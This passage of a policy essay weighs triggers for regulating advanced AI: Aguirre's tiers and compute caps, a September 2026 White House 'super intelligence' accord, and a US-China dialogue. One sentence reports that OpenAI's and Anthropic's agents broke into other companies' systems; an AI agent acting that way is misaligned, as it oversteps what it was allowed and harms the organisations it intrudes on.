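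He would also set an absolute limit on computation above these tiers, which countries could lift only by international agreement. He suggests limits of 10²⁷ operations for training, a hundred times the EU's threshold, and 10²⁰ operations per second for running a system. A computer running at the second limit would reach the first in about 116 days (10⁷ seconds).

His scheme addresses a gap in lists of particular dangers. A system that can do almost anything, do it well and act without supervision could cause harm in ways that no list includes. The three properties together are also a better guide to whether a system will replace workers than any one of them alone, since an employer who has to supervise every step still needs employees.

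The most practical objection to Aguirre's tiers is that someone has to decide when a system is "strong" in each property. Like the level schemes, the tiers lack an agreed list of tasks. A regulator could therefore rate the same uneven system strong or weak in generality, and depending on that rating, its developer might need registration before training or nothing at all.

Autonomy is especially hard to assess because users can add it later. A developer might sell a model that only gives advice, and a customer could write a short program that carries out the advice and asks for more. A regulator could close this loophole by judging how autonomous a skilled customer could make the model. But most capable, general models would then count as highly autonomous too, so developers would lose the incentive to build less autonomous ones.

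Counting properties can also rank a less dangerous system above a more dangerous one. A narrow system that designed viruses would be strong in only one property, while a moderately skilled office assistant could be strong in two. Aguirre allows requirements in the lower tier to depend on risk, so a good regulator would still examine the virus-designing system before release. But the scheme wouldn't require its developer to register before training, even though a thief could steal the model before anyone examined it.

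Another objection to the limit on computation is that a country that adopts it alone will fall behind. Donald Trump said in September 2026, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins." Aguirre proposes an international agreement, with controls on advanced chips to help countries check that others are complying. Inspectors can count chips, so these checks are more feasible than checks on "intelligence". It is unclear whether governments would agree to them. Also in September 2026, the United States and China showed that they were far from sharing a common vocabulary.

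### "Super intelligence" in September 2026

Trump made the remark on 29 September, when he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The same day, he ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes his reason for the change: "the word super is the best word of all and it's the simplest".

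The change of name from "AI" to "super intelligence" doesn't raise the standard a system must meet, so in official correspondence the new term covers even a spam filter on a government computer. Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* explains that an executive order cannot amend a statute, so the definition of AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 still stands. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence, which is good evidence that the government did not have one. Congress would have to pass the proposed definition.

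The accord doesn't seem to set a threshold either. Its text, as quoted by IANS and other outlets, applies to companies that develop and deploy frontier models. It calls for them to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or specify a testing method.

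The accord has no threshold and covers a company only if its leader signed, whatever the company's models can do. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Nadella, the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and executives from AMD and Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign. Relying on signatures works for a voluntary promise with no legal penalties. But the text also suggests that governments might later turn the four steps into law, and a law would need to identify the companies and models it covered.

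The agreement between the United States and China is even vaguer. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement the next day called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither government appears to have published a definition of super intelligence. They can warn each other about a dangerous incident without one, but they would need something measurable, such as a limit on computation or a ban on a particular ability, before either could accuse the other of breaking an agreement.

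### Comparing the triggers

The rules and proposals above rely on four kinds of trigger. Several combine more than one.

| Trigger | How early it acts | How someone could game it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| General level, such as AGI | Late, because experts have to test many abilities and agree on the result | Choose favourable tasks, baselines or harnesses | An expert panel, a regulator or a court, with no accepted test |
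| Training computation | Before or during training | Use more efficient methods, imitate a larger model or move computation to the time of use | The developer calculates it, and a regulator can check |
| Specific capability | After some training, ideally before release | Test half-heartedly, or write the threshold narrowly | Usually the developer, sometimes with outside testers |
| Observed harm | After someone has suffered it | Hide the incident or dispute its cause | Investigators, regulators and courts |

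Whether a company gains by declaring a threshold too early or too late depends on what happens when it is reached. OpenAI would have gained by declaring AGI too early under its old clause with Microsoft. Its safety policy requires it to restrict a model that reaches Critical, so it would usually gain by declaring that too late. This makes a Critical designation more believable than a claim to have reached AGI, although a reputation for powerful cyber tools can also attract customers.

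Observed harm is the trigger with the strongest evidence behind it, and governments often act only after harm has occurred. The White House accord followed reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had broken into other companies' systems, and it includes a request that companies prevent such break-ins. Learning from the first incident may be acceptable for a hacked website but not for an engineered pandemic, which is the main argument for triggers that apply earlier and are sometimes wrong.

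A regulator can use one trigger, such as a computation threshold, to decide where to apply another, such as safety test results. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year and thorough safety tests cost $1 million per model, so testing them all would cost $1 billion. If only 30 models exceed the computation threshold, testing those would cost $30 million, and the regulator could use the results to set precautions for each one. It could spend another $10 million testing ten smaller models with worrying features, such as training on genetic data. Incident reports would then help it find dangerous models among the 960 it had not tested and decide whether the computation threshold needed to change.
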